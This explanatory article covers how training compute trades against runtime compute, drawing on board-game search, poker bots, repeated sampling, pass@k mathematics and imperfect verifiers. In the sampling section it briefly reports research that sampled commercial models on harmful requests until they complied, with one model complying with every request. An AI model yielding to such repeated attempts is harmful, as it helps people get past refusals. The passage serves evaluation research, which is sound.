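# Trading training compute against runtime compute to reach a given AI capability

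## What is exchanged, and how the exchange is measured

An AI model uses computation once when its developer trains it, and again each time someone runs it to get an answer. More computation at either stage can improve the answers. The developer can train a stronger model, or whoever runs a weaker one can let it reason for longer, sample many attempts and keep the best, or search through possible solutions. Two different systems can therefore reach the same score on the same test, with one using less computation in training and more for each answer than the other. How far one kind of computation can replace the other, and at what rate, is a question for machine learning research that now also matters to forecasting and regulation.

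For several years, nearly all the attention went to training compute. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) showed that a language model's prediction error falls as a power law in model size, the amount of data and training compute. Interest in runtime compute grew in September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1, a reasoning model (a language model trained through reinforcement learning, or practice with rewards, to work through a problem at length before answering). *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) reprints OpenAI's chart for o1, in which the score on a hard mathematics test rises with both the compute used for reinforcement learning and the compute used for each attempt at the test. The effect of runtime compute matters to regulators because some laws use training compute as a proxy for capability. The EU's AI Act, for instance, puts extra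 duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Ord worries that a model below such a threshold could perform like one above it if run at great expense.

### Counting the operations

Compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP/s means FLOP per second and measures a chip's speed. The totals are so large that people compare them in orders of magnitude, or OOM, where one OOM is a factor of ten. Fractional values work the same way, so 1.4 OOM is a factor of 10^1.4, or about 25.

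A language model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token, the computer multiplies each parameter by some value and adds the product to a running sum. That is two floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter, so a model with N parameters uses about 2N FLOP per token, as *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) explains. The compute used to run a model is called runtime compute, inference compute or test-time compute.

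Training a model on a token takes three times as much compute as running the model on it. For a model with N parameters, *MoRE* (2026) gives 2N FLOP for the forward pass and 4N for the backward pass, half to compute how the error depends on each layer's inputs and half to compute how it depends on the parameters. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND FLOP.

Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind published in 2022, has 70 billion parameters, so running it takes about 140 billion FLOP per token. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule of thumb that came out of the Chinchilla work, which is that about 20 training tokens per parameter yields the lowest error for a given amount of training compute. For a model of Chinchilla's size, that means 1.4 trillion tokens and roughly 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute. A thousand-token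 answer takes 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, so the training run takes as much compute as about four billion answers.

The parameter count N appears in both formulas, so a model's size links the two kinds of compute. At 20 training tokens per parameter, training takes 120N² FLOP and running the model takes 2N FLOP per token. A developer who uses ten times as much training compute therefore gets a model about 3.2 times as large, which needs about 3.2 times as much compute per token. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023), a study for the research institute Epoch AI, found this square-root pattern, with considerable scatter, in language models published since 2012. For GPT-3, it gives 3 × 10²³ FLOP for training and 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP for one pass through the model. Techniques for trading one kind of compute for the other loosen this link by changing the model's size or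 the number of passes per answer.

Both formulas are approximations. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which pass each token through only a few of their sub-networks. For these models, N has to be the number of parameters active for one token, which is how *Hugging Carbon* (2026) estimates training compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, has 117 billion parameters but uses 5.1 billion per token, according to *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026). The 2N rule also leaves out part of the computation for attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the ones before it. *What Does a Token Cost?* (2026) counts m(m+1)/2 pairs of positions for a prompt of m tokens, so a prompt ten times longer needs about a hundred times as many comparisons.

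### Four uses of runtime compute

People run trained models for several reasons, and arguments about replacing training compute often slide from one to another.

Runtime compute can **make one answer better** through longer reasoning, repeated attempts or search. This use can replace training compute because it changes what the system can do on a given task. But *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) points out that training improves every future answer, while extra runtime compute improves only the current one. An advantage of runtime compute is that the user can save it for hard questions.

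**Running more AI workers.** An AI worker is one running copy of a model doing tasks that a person would otherwise do. A thousand copies on a thousand tasks do more work, but each works at the level of a single copy, so running more copies doesn't replace training. It does use chips that could otherwise be used to improve each answer. Ord notes that if every answer takes 100 times more compute, the same data centre can run only a hundredth as many copies, or the same number at a hundredth of the speed. The two uses differ in purpose, so if a thousand copies work on one problem and only the best solution is kept, the compute has gone into improving one answer.

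**Serving many users.** Villalobos and Atkinson imagine 300 million people who each send one 1,000-token query a day, or about 110 trillion tokens a year. For a model of GPT-3's size, processing those tokens would take about ten times as much compute as training on the recommended amount of data. Serving more users doesn't improve any single answer, but it multiplies the compute used per answer by a larger number of answers. The number of users therefore affects whether a developer would want to save on training compute at all.

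**Generating data for further training.** A developer can have a model write out solutions, keep the good ones and train a new model on them. Reinforcement learning also has the model produce attempts and then learn from them. Ord counts the compute used to run the model in both cases as training compute, because the result is a better model. It can replace other training, such as a longer first phase on human text, but it still counts toward total training compute. The amounts are no longer small. xAI reportedly used roughly as much compute for reinforcement learning on Grok 4 as for the model's first training phase. The 6ND rule undercounts this compute because it leaves out the 2N operations per token needed to generate the practice text.

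Any measurement of the exchange between training and runtime compute has to hold the task fixed. Runtime compute per task has climbed steeply since reasoning models appeared, but Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, observes that models have also moved on to larger tasks. A model that writes a whole program uses more tokens than one that writes a single function, but those extra tokens don't replace any training compute.

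### The equal-capability curve

An equal-capability curve shows the combinations of training compute and runtime compute per answer that just reach a given score on a given task, such as 70% on a set of science questions. Training compute is on the horizontal axis and runtime compute per answer is on the vertical axis. Both are measured in orders of magnitude (OOM), so each unit is a factor of ten.

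In the middle, the curve slopes down to the right, because a model trained with more compute needs less runtime compute to reach the same score. Towards the upper left, the curve steepens until it is practically vertical, because training compute is so low there that more runtime compute can no longer make up for further cuts. For example, a model that never produces a correct solution gains nothing from another thousand attempts. Towards the lower right, the curve flattens out, and more training no longer reduces the runtime compute per answer. The model must still generate at least one answer, and a model with N parameters uses 2N FLOP per token however long its developer trained it. Ruiloba Portilla calls such curves L-shaped. A higher target score gives another curve, further up and to the right.

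Measured curves can be less tidy than this. If a developer enlarges a model without adding training compute, the model trains on less text, and past some point it performs worse and also takes more compute to run. The curve connecting equal scores then bends back on itself. Villalobos and Atkinson therefore keep only the efficient combinations, where reducing one kind of compute requires more of the other to reach the same score.

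The *exchange rate* is the number of OOM of runtime compute needed to save one OOM of training compute at equal performance. It varies along a bent curve, and Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* treats it as a local elasticity, the slope of the curve at the developer's current position. The *exchange range*, or span, is the number of OOM a developer can trade before the curve turns vertical or flat. The curve turns gradually, so the end of the range depends on a chosen cutoff. Villalobos and Atkinson end it where the marginal rate gets worse than 6 to 1, and a stricter cutoff would give shorter ranges from the same data. They also state each range as two numbers, one for each kind of compute, such as 1 OOM of training against 1.45 OOM of runtime for program-writing with only a few submissions allowed.

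The simplest case has a formula. Let T be training compute and R runtime compute per answer, and suppose that

performance = a log T + b log R,

with logarithms to base 10. Suppose also that a test score rises by 7 points for each OOM of training (a = 7) and by 5 points for each OOM of runtime (b = 5). A developer who trains with ten times less compute loses 7 points. Winning them back takes 7/5 = 1.4 OOM of runtime compute, or about 25 times more per answer. The exchange rate is always a/b in this setting, whatever the starting point.

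At a rate of 1.4, cutting Chinchilla's training compute tenfold, from 5.9 × 10²³ to 5.9 × 10²² FLOP, would raise the compute per answer from 1.4 × 10¹⁴ to about 3.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. The extra compute would use up the saving after roughly 160 million answers. A hundredfold cut in training would require 2.8 OOM more compute per answer, or about 630 times as much. The formula is doubtful for a cut this large, because it describes a straight line with no ends and so can only be right in the middle of a real curve.

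### Tokens, FLOP, time and money

An exchange rate also depends on the unit used to measure runtime compute. Two units give different rates when the conversion between them differs for the two systems being compared, as it usually does. A fixed price per FLOP would cancel out, because the rate compares ratios.

Tokens are the easiest measure to count but probably the most misleading, because a smaller model uses less compute per token. Roberts and colleagues set a budget of 140 billion FLOP, which is enough for one pass through a 70-billion-parameter model or ten passes through a model a tenth of the size. If two models both follow the 20-tokens-per-parameter rule and one is trained with ten times less compute, that model is 3.2 times smaller. If it needs 25 times as many tokens to match the larger model, it needs only 8 times as many FLOP. The exchange rate, in orders of magnitude of runtime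 compute per tenfold cut in training compute, is then 1.4 when measured in tokens but 0.9 when measured in FLOP. Similarly, a rate of 1.4 in FLOP is equivalent to 1.9 in tokens.

Ruiloba Portilla reports the figure of 1.4 from data on published models. The comparison counts the tokens that the best models in each band of training compute needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Models with ten times less training compute needed 1.6 million tokens against 111,300, which is a factor of about 14, or 1.16 OOM rather than 1.4. The comparison also measures tokens rather than FLOP, and the models differ in much besides training compute. There is no standard way to convert tokens to FLOP. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took nine times more training compute than gpt-oss-20b, yet it uses 5.1 billion parameters per token against 3.6 billion, so for this pair the ratio of tokens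 is close to the ratio of FLOP. The figure of 1.4 is best treated as a round number for working examples.

FLOP counts are biased too, because they omit the time a chip spends fetching its stored record of earlier tokens from memory to write each new one. *Kinetics* (2025) includes memory access for models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and concludes that earlier work significantly overestimated small models. In long answers, the resources needed depend mainly on attention rather than parameter count, so a small model loses much of its advantage when it works longer to catch up with a larger one.

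How much waiting time the extra runtime compute adds depends on whether the work can run in parallel. Running 25 separate attempts on 25 times as many chips takes about as long as running one, so the trade adds almost no waiting time. A chain of reasoning that is 25 times as long makes the user wait 25 times as long, if the model generates tokens at the same speed.

Comparisons in dollars also depend on when the prices were recorded, because the dollar cost of reaching a given capability falls over time, as Epoch AI points out in *how persistent is the inference cost burden*, a reply to Ord. Ruiloba Portilla estimates a median fall of 73-fold a year for a fixed score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of several tests, though other ways of averaging the same data give anything from 27-fold to 32,000-fold. If one system's price is a year older than the other's, the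 comparison may measure little except that fall.

Better algorithms account for part of the decline, and they also shift the whole equal-capability curve towards less compute. Forecasters often allow for this by counting *effective compute*, which is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a new method reaches an old result with a quarter of the FLOP, each FLOP spent on the new method counts as four. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, builds a forecasting model on effective compute.

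Davidson studies *takeoff*, which he measures from the point when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to the point when it could readily automate all of them. He weights the tasks by their economic value in 2020.

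## Search in board games, where the exchange was first measured

Researchers measured this exchange cleanly in board games three years before OpenAI announced o1. The developer of a game-playing program can use more compute to train its neural network or to have the program look further ahead before each move. A single setting controls how far it looks ahead, so the two kinds of compute are easy to vary separately.

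### How the search works

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, is an algorithm that learns a two-player game entirely by playing against itself. As *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes, its network takes a board position and produces an estimate of the position's value, meaning how well the player to move is likely to do, along with a probability for each possible move. The program could simply play the most probable move, which takes one run of the network. Monte Carlo tree search uses more runs to improve on that first guess. It builds a tree of possible future positions, one node at a time:

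1. Starting from the current position, the program follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. At each step it takes the move with the highest Q + cP√N/(1 + n). Here Q is the average value found so far after that move, P is the network's probability for the move, n is how often the search has tried it, N is how often the search has visited the position before it, and c is a constant.
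2. The program adds the new position to the tree as a node and runs the network on it once. If the game is over at that point, the actual result takes the place of the network's estimate.
3. The program passes the value back up the path and updates Q and n for every move along it. The sign flips at each level, because a good position for one player is a bad one for the other.
4. When the program has used up its budget of nodes, it plays the move it has tried most often.

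The formula in step 1 balances moves that look good against moves the search has rarely tried. Suppose c is 1 and the search has visited a position 16 times. One move has a network probability of 0.5 and an average value of 0.1 over ten tries, so it scores 0.1 + 0.5 × 4/11, or about 0.28. Another has a probability of only 0.1, but its single try gave a value of 0.2, so it scores 0.2 + 0.1 × 4/2 = 0.4. The next pass therefore tries the second move. If that move keeps doing well, the search ends up choosing it even though the network gave it a lower probability.

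Each node takes one run of the network, so for a given network the compute per move is proportional to the number of nodes. AlphaZero also searches during training, when the network learns to predict the moves the search produces, but this search can be a different size from the one used in play.

### Fifteen times the search for ten times the training

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) used this freedom to measure the exchange in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. The board can be any size. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style agents on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, with networks that ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. He saved 2,800 snapshots from different stages of training and had each pair of snapshots play 1,024 games.

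The results of those games gave each snapshot an Elo rating, as used in chess. Only differences between ratings matter. A player rated d points above an opponent should win a fraction 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their games, so a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Jones used MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, to set perfect play to zero, so weaker players have negative ratings.

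Very small training runs produced agents no better than random play. Above that level, the best agents gained about 500 Elo for each OOM of training compute until they reached perfect play. On the 9×9 board, random and perfect play are about 2,000 Elo apart, or roughly four OOM of training compute. Jones observes that an agent with twice its opponent's compute wins about two thirds of the time, as would happen if each player drew random numbers in proportion to its compute and the highest number won. In that toy game, each OOM adds exactly 400 Elo, slightly less than in Hex.

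These ratings all came from agents that searched 64 nodes per move, both in training and in the rated games. Jones then took snapshots of agents trained on the 9×9 board and varied only the number of nodes they searched per move in play, from 1 to 512. With ten times more training compute, an agent needed about one-fifteenth as much compute per move to reach the same Elo. The exchange rate is therefore log₁₀ 15, or about 1.2 OOM of runtime compute for each OOM of training compute.

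The relationship held down to a search of a single node, where the program runs its network once and plays the result.

Jones had expected to need much less runtime compute than training compute for the same improvement, because a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across all the positions that might come up. The near-even rate surprised him. That rate compares multiples of two very different amounts of compute. Jones found that a network needing about 500,000 FLOP per run was enough for perfect play on the 9×9 board, so a 32-node search with it takes 16 million FLOP, and a search 15 times larger takes 240 million. His largest training runs took about 10¹⁷ FLOP. Cutting one of those runs to a tenth of its size would save enough compute to use the larger search on roughly 400 million moves.

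### Why the exchange runs out near perfect play

A single rate can't hold everywhere, because no agent can improve on perfect play. Villalobos and Atkinson repeated and extended Jones's experiment and fitted a formula with limits built in:

Elo = E + S₁(log C) + S₂(log M)

C is training compute, M is the number of search nodes, E is a constant, and S₁ and S₂ are S-curves, which start flat, rise and then level off. Their form comes from *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) and also fits Jones's search data. In those data, the search used in training stayed at 64 nodes, so the S-shape comes entirely from the search used in play.

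Villalobos and Atkinson found that at weak play, a little over 1.6 orders of magnitude (OOM) of search could replace 1 OOM of training. At strong play, 1.6 OOM of training replaced only 1.1 OOM of search. At perfect play, a single combination of training and search minimised both kinds of compute, so neither could replace the other. These figures cover the whole range of the exchange, including the ends where the curve bends. Jones's 1.2 is the slope in the middle of the range, so it and the 1.6 measure different things.

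The narrowing occurs because the gains from training and from search both level off. In the data, enlarging the network alone did not get agents past about −500 Elo, where a player wins about one game in nineteen against a perfect opponent. The rest had to come from more search. Suppose, in round numbers, that training can add at most 1,500 points to random play, search can add at most 500, and perfect play requires all 2,000. An agent that needs 1,000 points can get anywhere from none to 500 from search. An agent that needs 1,900 must get at least 1,400 from training and at least 400 from search, so only 100 points could come from either. An agent that needs 2,000 must get the maximum from both.

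The rate changes because each further OOM of training adds fewer points near the top of the S-curve, so it takes more training to make up for a smaller search. The same round numbers fit the result at weak play quite well. If search can add only about 500 points and an OOM of training is worth about 500, search can replace at most about one OOM of training.

The formula makes the simplifying assumption that a given amount of search adds the same number of points to a weak network as to a strong one. Villalobos and Atkinson fitted it only to agents whose size and training grew together in one particular way. They chose Hex because Jones's code and data were available, so both measurements come from one small game. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, by Neumann and Gros, reports similar scaling with training compute in Connect Four and Pentago, but this result doesn't show how training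 trades off against search in those games.

### Much larger claims from Go and poker

Noam Brown, who built several of the strongest poker programs, has argued that search can replace far more training than the Hex results suggest. His example in *Strategic Games*, a Stanford lecture on game-playing AI, is AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing predecessor of AlphaZero. It was rated about 5,200 Elo with search and about 3,000 without, and he puts the superhuman level at around 3,600. His rule of thumb is that gaining 120 Elo requires doubling either the model size and training or the amount of search. He concludes that the network without search would need about 100,000 times more model size and training to match its rating with search.

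The rule itself agrees well with Jones, since it implies an exchange rate of 1. The factor of 100,000 is much less certain, because it assumes that the rule holds for 17 doublings in a row, and in Hex the gains from training levelled off well before that. Go is a far harder game and its programs may have more room to improve, but nobody trained a network large enough to settle the question. Brown also rounds the gap to 2,000 points. With the full 2,200, the same rule gives a factor of about 330,000.

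Poker programs have been measured with and without search. Heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, the two-player game that researchers use as a benchmark, has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, far too many to solve directly. Developers therefore grouped similar hands together, solved the simplified game in advance and stored the result as a lookup table. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, added search to such tables. When play reached a certain point, the program solved the rest of the hand again in finer detail. They tested this on smaller versions of poker and measured how much each strategy would lose to the best possible opponent, in thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory bet) per hand. The search results below are for the variant that usually did best.

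| Game | Buckets | Loss without search | Loss with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small flop hold'em | 200 | 88.7 | 9.6 |
| Small flop hold'em | 30,000 | 9.1 | 1.7 |
| Large flop hold'em | 200 | 283.7 | 49.1 |
| Large flop hold'em | 30,000 | 41.4 | 8.8 |
| Turn hold'em | 200 | 684.6 | 113.3 |
| Turn hold'em | 20,000 | 345.5 | 70.7 |

In turn hold'em, using a hundred times more buckets only halved the loss, while search cut it by a factor of five to six. Brown describes a graph with much the same pattern in the Stanford lecture. He extends the line for play without search and finds that it would take about 100,000 times more buckets to match the search. He compares buckets to a model's parameters.

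The same table gives reasons to doubt that number. In small flop hold'em, 200 buckets with search did about as well as 30,000 without, so search was equivalent to about 150 times as many buckets. In the large version the factor was slightly smaller. Even in turn hold'em, Brown's extrapolation can't hold from every starting point. That game has about 55 million distinct situations at the turn for each sequence of bets, only about 2,800 times the 20,000 buckets in the largest table. Giving each situation its own bucket would leave no simplification to cause losses. Search clearly substituted for a great deal of training in poker, but the measured part of the exchange is nearer two or three OOM than five.

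Search is difficult in poker because a position has no fixed value when the players can't see each other's cards. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) illustrates this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which games involving scissors count double. The best strategy is to play rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. Against an opponent who also plays this way, every choice is worth zero on average, so a search that looks one move ahead can't identify the right mixture. It would rate always playing rock as equally good, though a program that did so would lose badly once the opponent noticed. The paper's solution is to let the simulated opponent choose among several strategies at the point where the search stops.

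The poker program Modicum used 700 core hours to compute its table in advance. It beat Slumbot, which had used about 250,000 core hours, and Baby Tartanian8, which had used about 2 million. Neither opponent searched, and Modicum lost to both when it played from its table without search. Search therefore made up for 2.6 orders of magnitude of advance computation in the first match and 3.5 in the second, although the winning margins were small and the programs also differed in other ways. At an average of 20 seconds per hand on four processor cores, Modicum could play about 90 million hands before it had used as much compute as Baby Tartanian8's table took. These matches don't give a meaningful exchange rate, because looking up a move in a table takes almost no compute, and any search takes enormously more.

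Brown's earlier bot for the full game, Claudico, lost to four professionals in 2015. Its successor, Libratus, searched in the later part of each hand and beat four top professionals over 120,000 hands, as Brown reports in *AI for Imperfect-Information Games*. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) explains that Libratus still needed a table for the early rounds, which Brown and colleagues estimate took millions of core hours to compute. Pluribus, a later program for six players, could stop its search after a few moves and cost less than $150 to train. Brown credits this to a better algorithm and thinks it would have been possible 20 years earlier. The saving in poker therefore came partly from new methods, which shift the whole equal-capability curve, and only partly from using more compute at runtime.

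### What games offer that language tasks don't

The rules of Hex determine exactly which position follows each move, so a program can search 20 moves ahead and reach only positions that could occur in a real game. The rules also determine who won, which takes almost no compute to check and leaves no room for dispute. The program can try a move, see where it leads and take it back as often as its compute allows. In poker, hidden cards make the search harder, but the rules are just as exact and the payoff is definite.

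A language model that drafts a business plan can also write and discard as many versions as its user will pay for. But it can't reliably simulate how customers would respond, and no rule decides which of two drafts is better, so someone or something has to judge them. A search guided by a poor judge will find drafts that the judge overrates. An agent that acts in the world may not be able to undo its actions. Computer programs with good tests and formal mathematical proofs are much closer to games. Villalobos and Atkinson expect checking to be easy only where a task has a concrete goal within a formal system, and they suggest hacking and chip design as examples that could matter economically.

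Search methods for games also depend heavily on the game. Brown, then at Meta's research lab FAIR and later at OpenAI, told the AI company Imbue in an interview that the methods for poker and Go were "relatively domain specific" and that a truly general way to use extra runtime compute could unlock a lot of potential. In *RL for LLMs*, Brown (2026) revisits the poker and Go results, asks whether language models have such a general method, and then discusses step-by-step reasoning, majority votes over many sampled answers, and o1.

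## Sampling many answers, and why cheap checking decides how far it goes

A language model chooses each token partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. The simplest way to use more runtime compute is to ask many times and keep a good answer. Unlike the search in Hex, this doesn't require exact rules or a tree of positions. Picking a good answer requires a *verifier*, meaning whatever checks whether an answer is right, such as a test suite, a proof checker, another model or a person. How much the extra answers help depends mostly on the verifier.

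### The chance that at least one attempt succeeds

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability that at least one succeeds is called pass@k:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 1%, a hundred attempts all fail with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance that at least one succeeds, pass@100, is therefore 63%. Reaching 99% takes about 460 attempts, so the last 360 add only 36 percentage points.

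When p is small, pass@k is very close to 1 − e^(−kp), which depends only on the product of k and p. A model that is ten times less likely to solve a problem therefore needs ten times as many samples to reach the same pass@k. If a tenfold cut in training compute cuts p tenfold, the weaker model needs ten times as many samples, but under the 20-tokens-per-parameter rule each sample takes 3.2 times less compute. Total runtime compute then rises only about 3.2-fold, or 0.5 OOM. If the same cut lowers p a hundredfold, the total rises about 32-fold, or 1.5 OOM. The amount of runtime compute needed to make up for less training depends on how steeply p rises with training, which differs from one problem to the next.

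The chance of success, p, also differs between problems within a single test, which makes average scores misleading. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro, an OpenAI model from 2025, solved six of 48 very hard mathematics problems in each of two runs with slightly different set-ups. If it had a 12.5% chance on every problem, the two runs together should have solved about 11 different problems. They solved eight, because four problems were solved in both runs. The model presumably had a good chance on a few problems and almost none on most of the others. Roberts and colleagues show that putting the average p into the formula overestimates the average pass@k whenever difficulty varies.

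### Why a whole test improves more slowly than a single problem

Bradley Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured repeated sampling over a much wider range. They sampled up to 10,000 answers per problem in school and competition mathematics, formal proofs and competitive programming. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real GitHub software issues, they made up to 250 attempts per issue. They counted a problem as solved if any answer was right, and called the share of solved problems *coverage*.

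Coverage rose greatly with more attempts. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct went from solving 15.9% of the GitHub issues with one attempt to 56% with 250, when the best single-attempt system solved 43%. Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, went from 0.02% to 7.1% on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. Pythia-160M, with 160 million parameters, went from 0.27% with one attempt to 57% with 10,000 on a sample of competition mathematics problems, though only the final answer counted, so some of those successes were probably lucky guesses. On CodeContests, every Pythia model scored zero even with 10,000 attempts, which puts them at the vertical end of the equal-capability curve, where more runtime compute doesn't make up for less training.

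With the same total FLOP for sampling, Llama-3-8B-Instruct always had higher coverage than the 70-billion-parameter version on three of the four tasks compared. On the fourth, CodeContests, the larger model was almost always better. Within a model family, the coverage curves had nearly the same shape when plotted against the logarithm of the number of samples, with a weaker model's curve shifted to the right. A weaker model therefore needs a roughly fixed multiple of the stronger model's samples to reach any given coverage.

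On a single problem, the chance of failure shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, but averaged over a whole test, it often shrinks only as a power law, which is far slower. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, trace the difference to problems the model almost never solves.

Suppose a test's problems have values of p spread evenly between 0 and 1. The expected share still unsolved after k attempts is the average of (1 − p)^k, which is 1/(k + 1). A tenth of the problems remain after 9 attempts, and a hundredth after 99. By contrast, a single problem with p = 50% has only a 0.2% chance of remaining unsolved after 9 attempts.

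More generally, the problems that survive k attempts are mostly those with p below about 1/k. If the share of problems with p below some small value x is proportional to x^b, the unsolved share is proportional to k^(−b). With b = 0.3, ten times more samples halve the unsolved share, and another ten times halve it again. Schaeffer and colleagues prove this for large k, and under mild conditions they also prove the converse, that a power law in the average implies this kind of pile-up of hard problems near zero. (They work with the negative logarithm of the average success rate, which is almost equal to the unsolved share once that share is small.)

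They checked the explanation on the Pythia results for 128 mathematics problems and on attempts to get commercial models to comply with 159 harmful requests. Each problem and each request followed its own exponential. One model, Llama 3 8B, improved faster than any power law on the harmful requests. Every request succeeded against it within the sampling budget, so there were no nearly impossible cases to slow the average.

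By the same reasoning, a researcher can estimate how p varies across problems from a modest number of attempts, then calculate the benefit of more samples. In tests on synthetic data, this reached the same accuracy as extending the curve directly, with two to four orders of magnitude less compute. For the hardest problems, p is still a guess. If a model fails 10,000 times in a row, p may be one in 20,000 or it may be zero.

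### Producing a right answer and picking it out

Coverage assumes that someone recognises the right answer when it appears. Brown and colleagues had a proof checker for the formal proofs and a set of tests for the programming tasks. For ordinary mathematics problems, they tried three ways of choosing without an answer key: picking the most common final answer, picking the answer that a separate scoring model rated highest, and taking a vote weighted by those ratings.

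None of these methods improved as fast as coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the samples. On competition mathematics, using a hundred times more compute to go from 100 samples to 10,000 raised the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 82.9% to 98.4%. Over the same range, the share of problems for which the best of the three methods selected a correct answer rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

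If the model gives the right answer 1% of the time and a particular wrong answer 5% of the time, drawing more samples makes voting more certain to pick the wrong one. This limit doesn't apply to the scoring model. Brown and colleagues read 105 of the worked solutions behind correct answers to school-level problems and found valid reasoning in over 90% of them, so a better judge could have used the reasoning to help identify correct answers. These models were from 2024, and both generators and judges have improved a great deal since.

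AlphaCode, a system that DeepMind built for programming contests, had to solve both halves of the problem. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, had it write up to a million programs per problem. Contests penalise wrong submissions, so they allowed themselves ten. They chose the ten as follows:

1. They ran every program on the few example tests printed in the problem statement. This removed about 99% of the programs, which could still leave thousands.
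2. A second model wrote additional test inputs, and the system grouped programs that produced the same outputs. Nobody knew the correct outputs, but the grouping didn't need them.
3. The system submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest. Correct programs all behave alike, while wrong ones tend to go wrong in different ways.

With this method, the 41-billion-parameter model solved 21.0% of the validation problems from a thousand samples, 26.2% from ten thousand, 31.8% from a hundred thousand and 34.2% from a million. When Li and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any sample was correct, the score rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of samples. Larger models also gained more from each tenfold increase in samples. This may be consistent with the parallel curves in *Large Language Monkeys*, despite the apparent conflict, because weaker models could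 still be on the flat lower part of a shared S-curve.

Villalobos and Atkinson fitted formulas to AlphaCode's results. They extrapolate that when the verifier can check every sample, 6 orders of magnitude (OOM) of runtime compute could replace 3 OOM of training compute. With only ten submissions, 1.45 OOM of runtime compute replaced 1 OOM of training compute, and then further samples stopped helping. When samples are easy to check, the exchange therefore works over a wider range and can save more training compute, though at a worse rate of 2 to 1 instead of 1.45 to 1.

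Villalobos and Atkinson have little confidence in the larger figure. It extends the fitted curve over twice the range of the data, and the formula assumes that enough samples will solve every problem. But the score of Minerva, a mathematics model from Google, levelled off after a certain number of samples, even though any correct sample counted. Villalobos and Atkinson say that AlphaCode's score might well do the same with enough samples, which would make their formula for unlimited checking wrong. The figure of 1.45 has firmer support because it stays closer to the data, although it too comes from one system and one kind of task.

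### The limit set by a verifier that makes mistakes

AlphaCode's example tests let many wrong programs through, and drawing more samples doesn't help with that. Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and also accepts a wrong answer with probability f, its false-positive rate. Each attempt then ends in one of three ways. It is right and accepted with probability p, wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)f, or rejected. Among the accepted answers, the share that are right is

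p / (p + (1 − p)f)

The number of samples k doesn't appear in this formula. More samples make it more likely that the verifier accepts something, but they don't make an accepted answer more likely to be correct. If p and f are both 1%, about half of accepted answers are correct, whether the model makes a hundred attempts or a million.

The formula is easier to read as odds. The odds that an accepted answer is right are the model's own odds, p/(1 − p), divided by the verifier's false-positive rate, f. A 1% false-positive rate multiplies the odds by 100, so if a model is right half the time, 99% of its accepted answers are right. A model that is right 1% of the time needs a false-positive rate of about one in 10,000 to reach the same accuracy. A weaker model thus needs a stricter verifier as well as more attempts, and more sampling compute provides only the attempts.

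A verifier can also reject right answers. This is less serious than accepting wrong ones, because the model can keep trying. The rejections waste samples, but they make a problem unsolvable only if the verifier rejects every right answer the model can write. Brown and colleagues found that for 35 of 122 CodeContests problems, the tests rejected at least one solution that the dataset itself lists as correct.

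To find out how often programs that pass real tests are wrong, Li and colleagues inspected by hand one accepted program for each of 50 problems. With the tests first available for their dataset, 62% of the accepted programs were wrong. They cut this to 4% by altering existing inputs to generate many more tests and by dropping problems with too few tests. For HumanEval, a widely used set of short programming exercises, the figure was 30%. These percentages are shares of accepted programs, so they correspond to one minus the formula above, not to f.

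Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied how such tests affect whether a weak model can match a stronger one by sampling more. They drew at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval and 50 on a similar set, MBPP. They used the original tests as the verifier, then checked the accepted programs against much larger hidden test suites. Among the programs that passed the original tests, a higher proportion of the weaker models' programs were wrong. In several cases, a weak model's accepted programs were correct less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so no amount of sampling could make the weak model match it.

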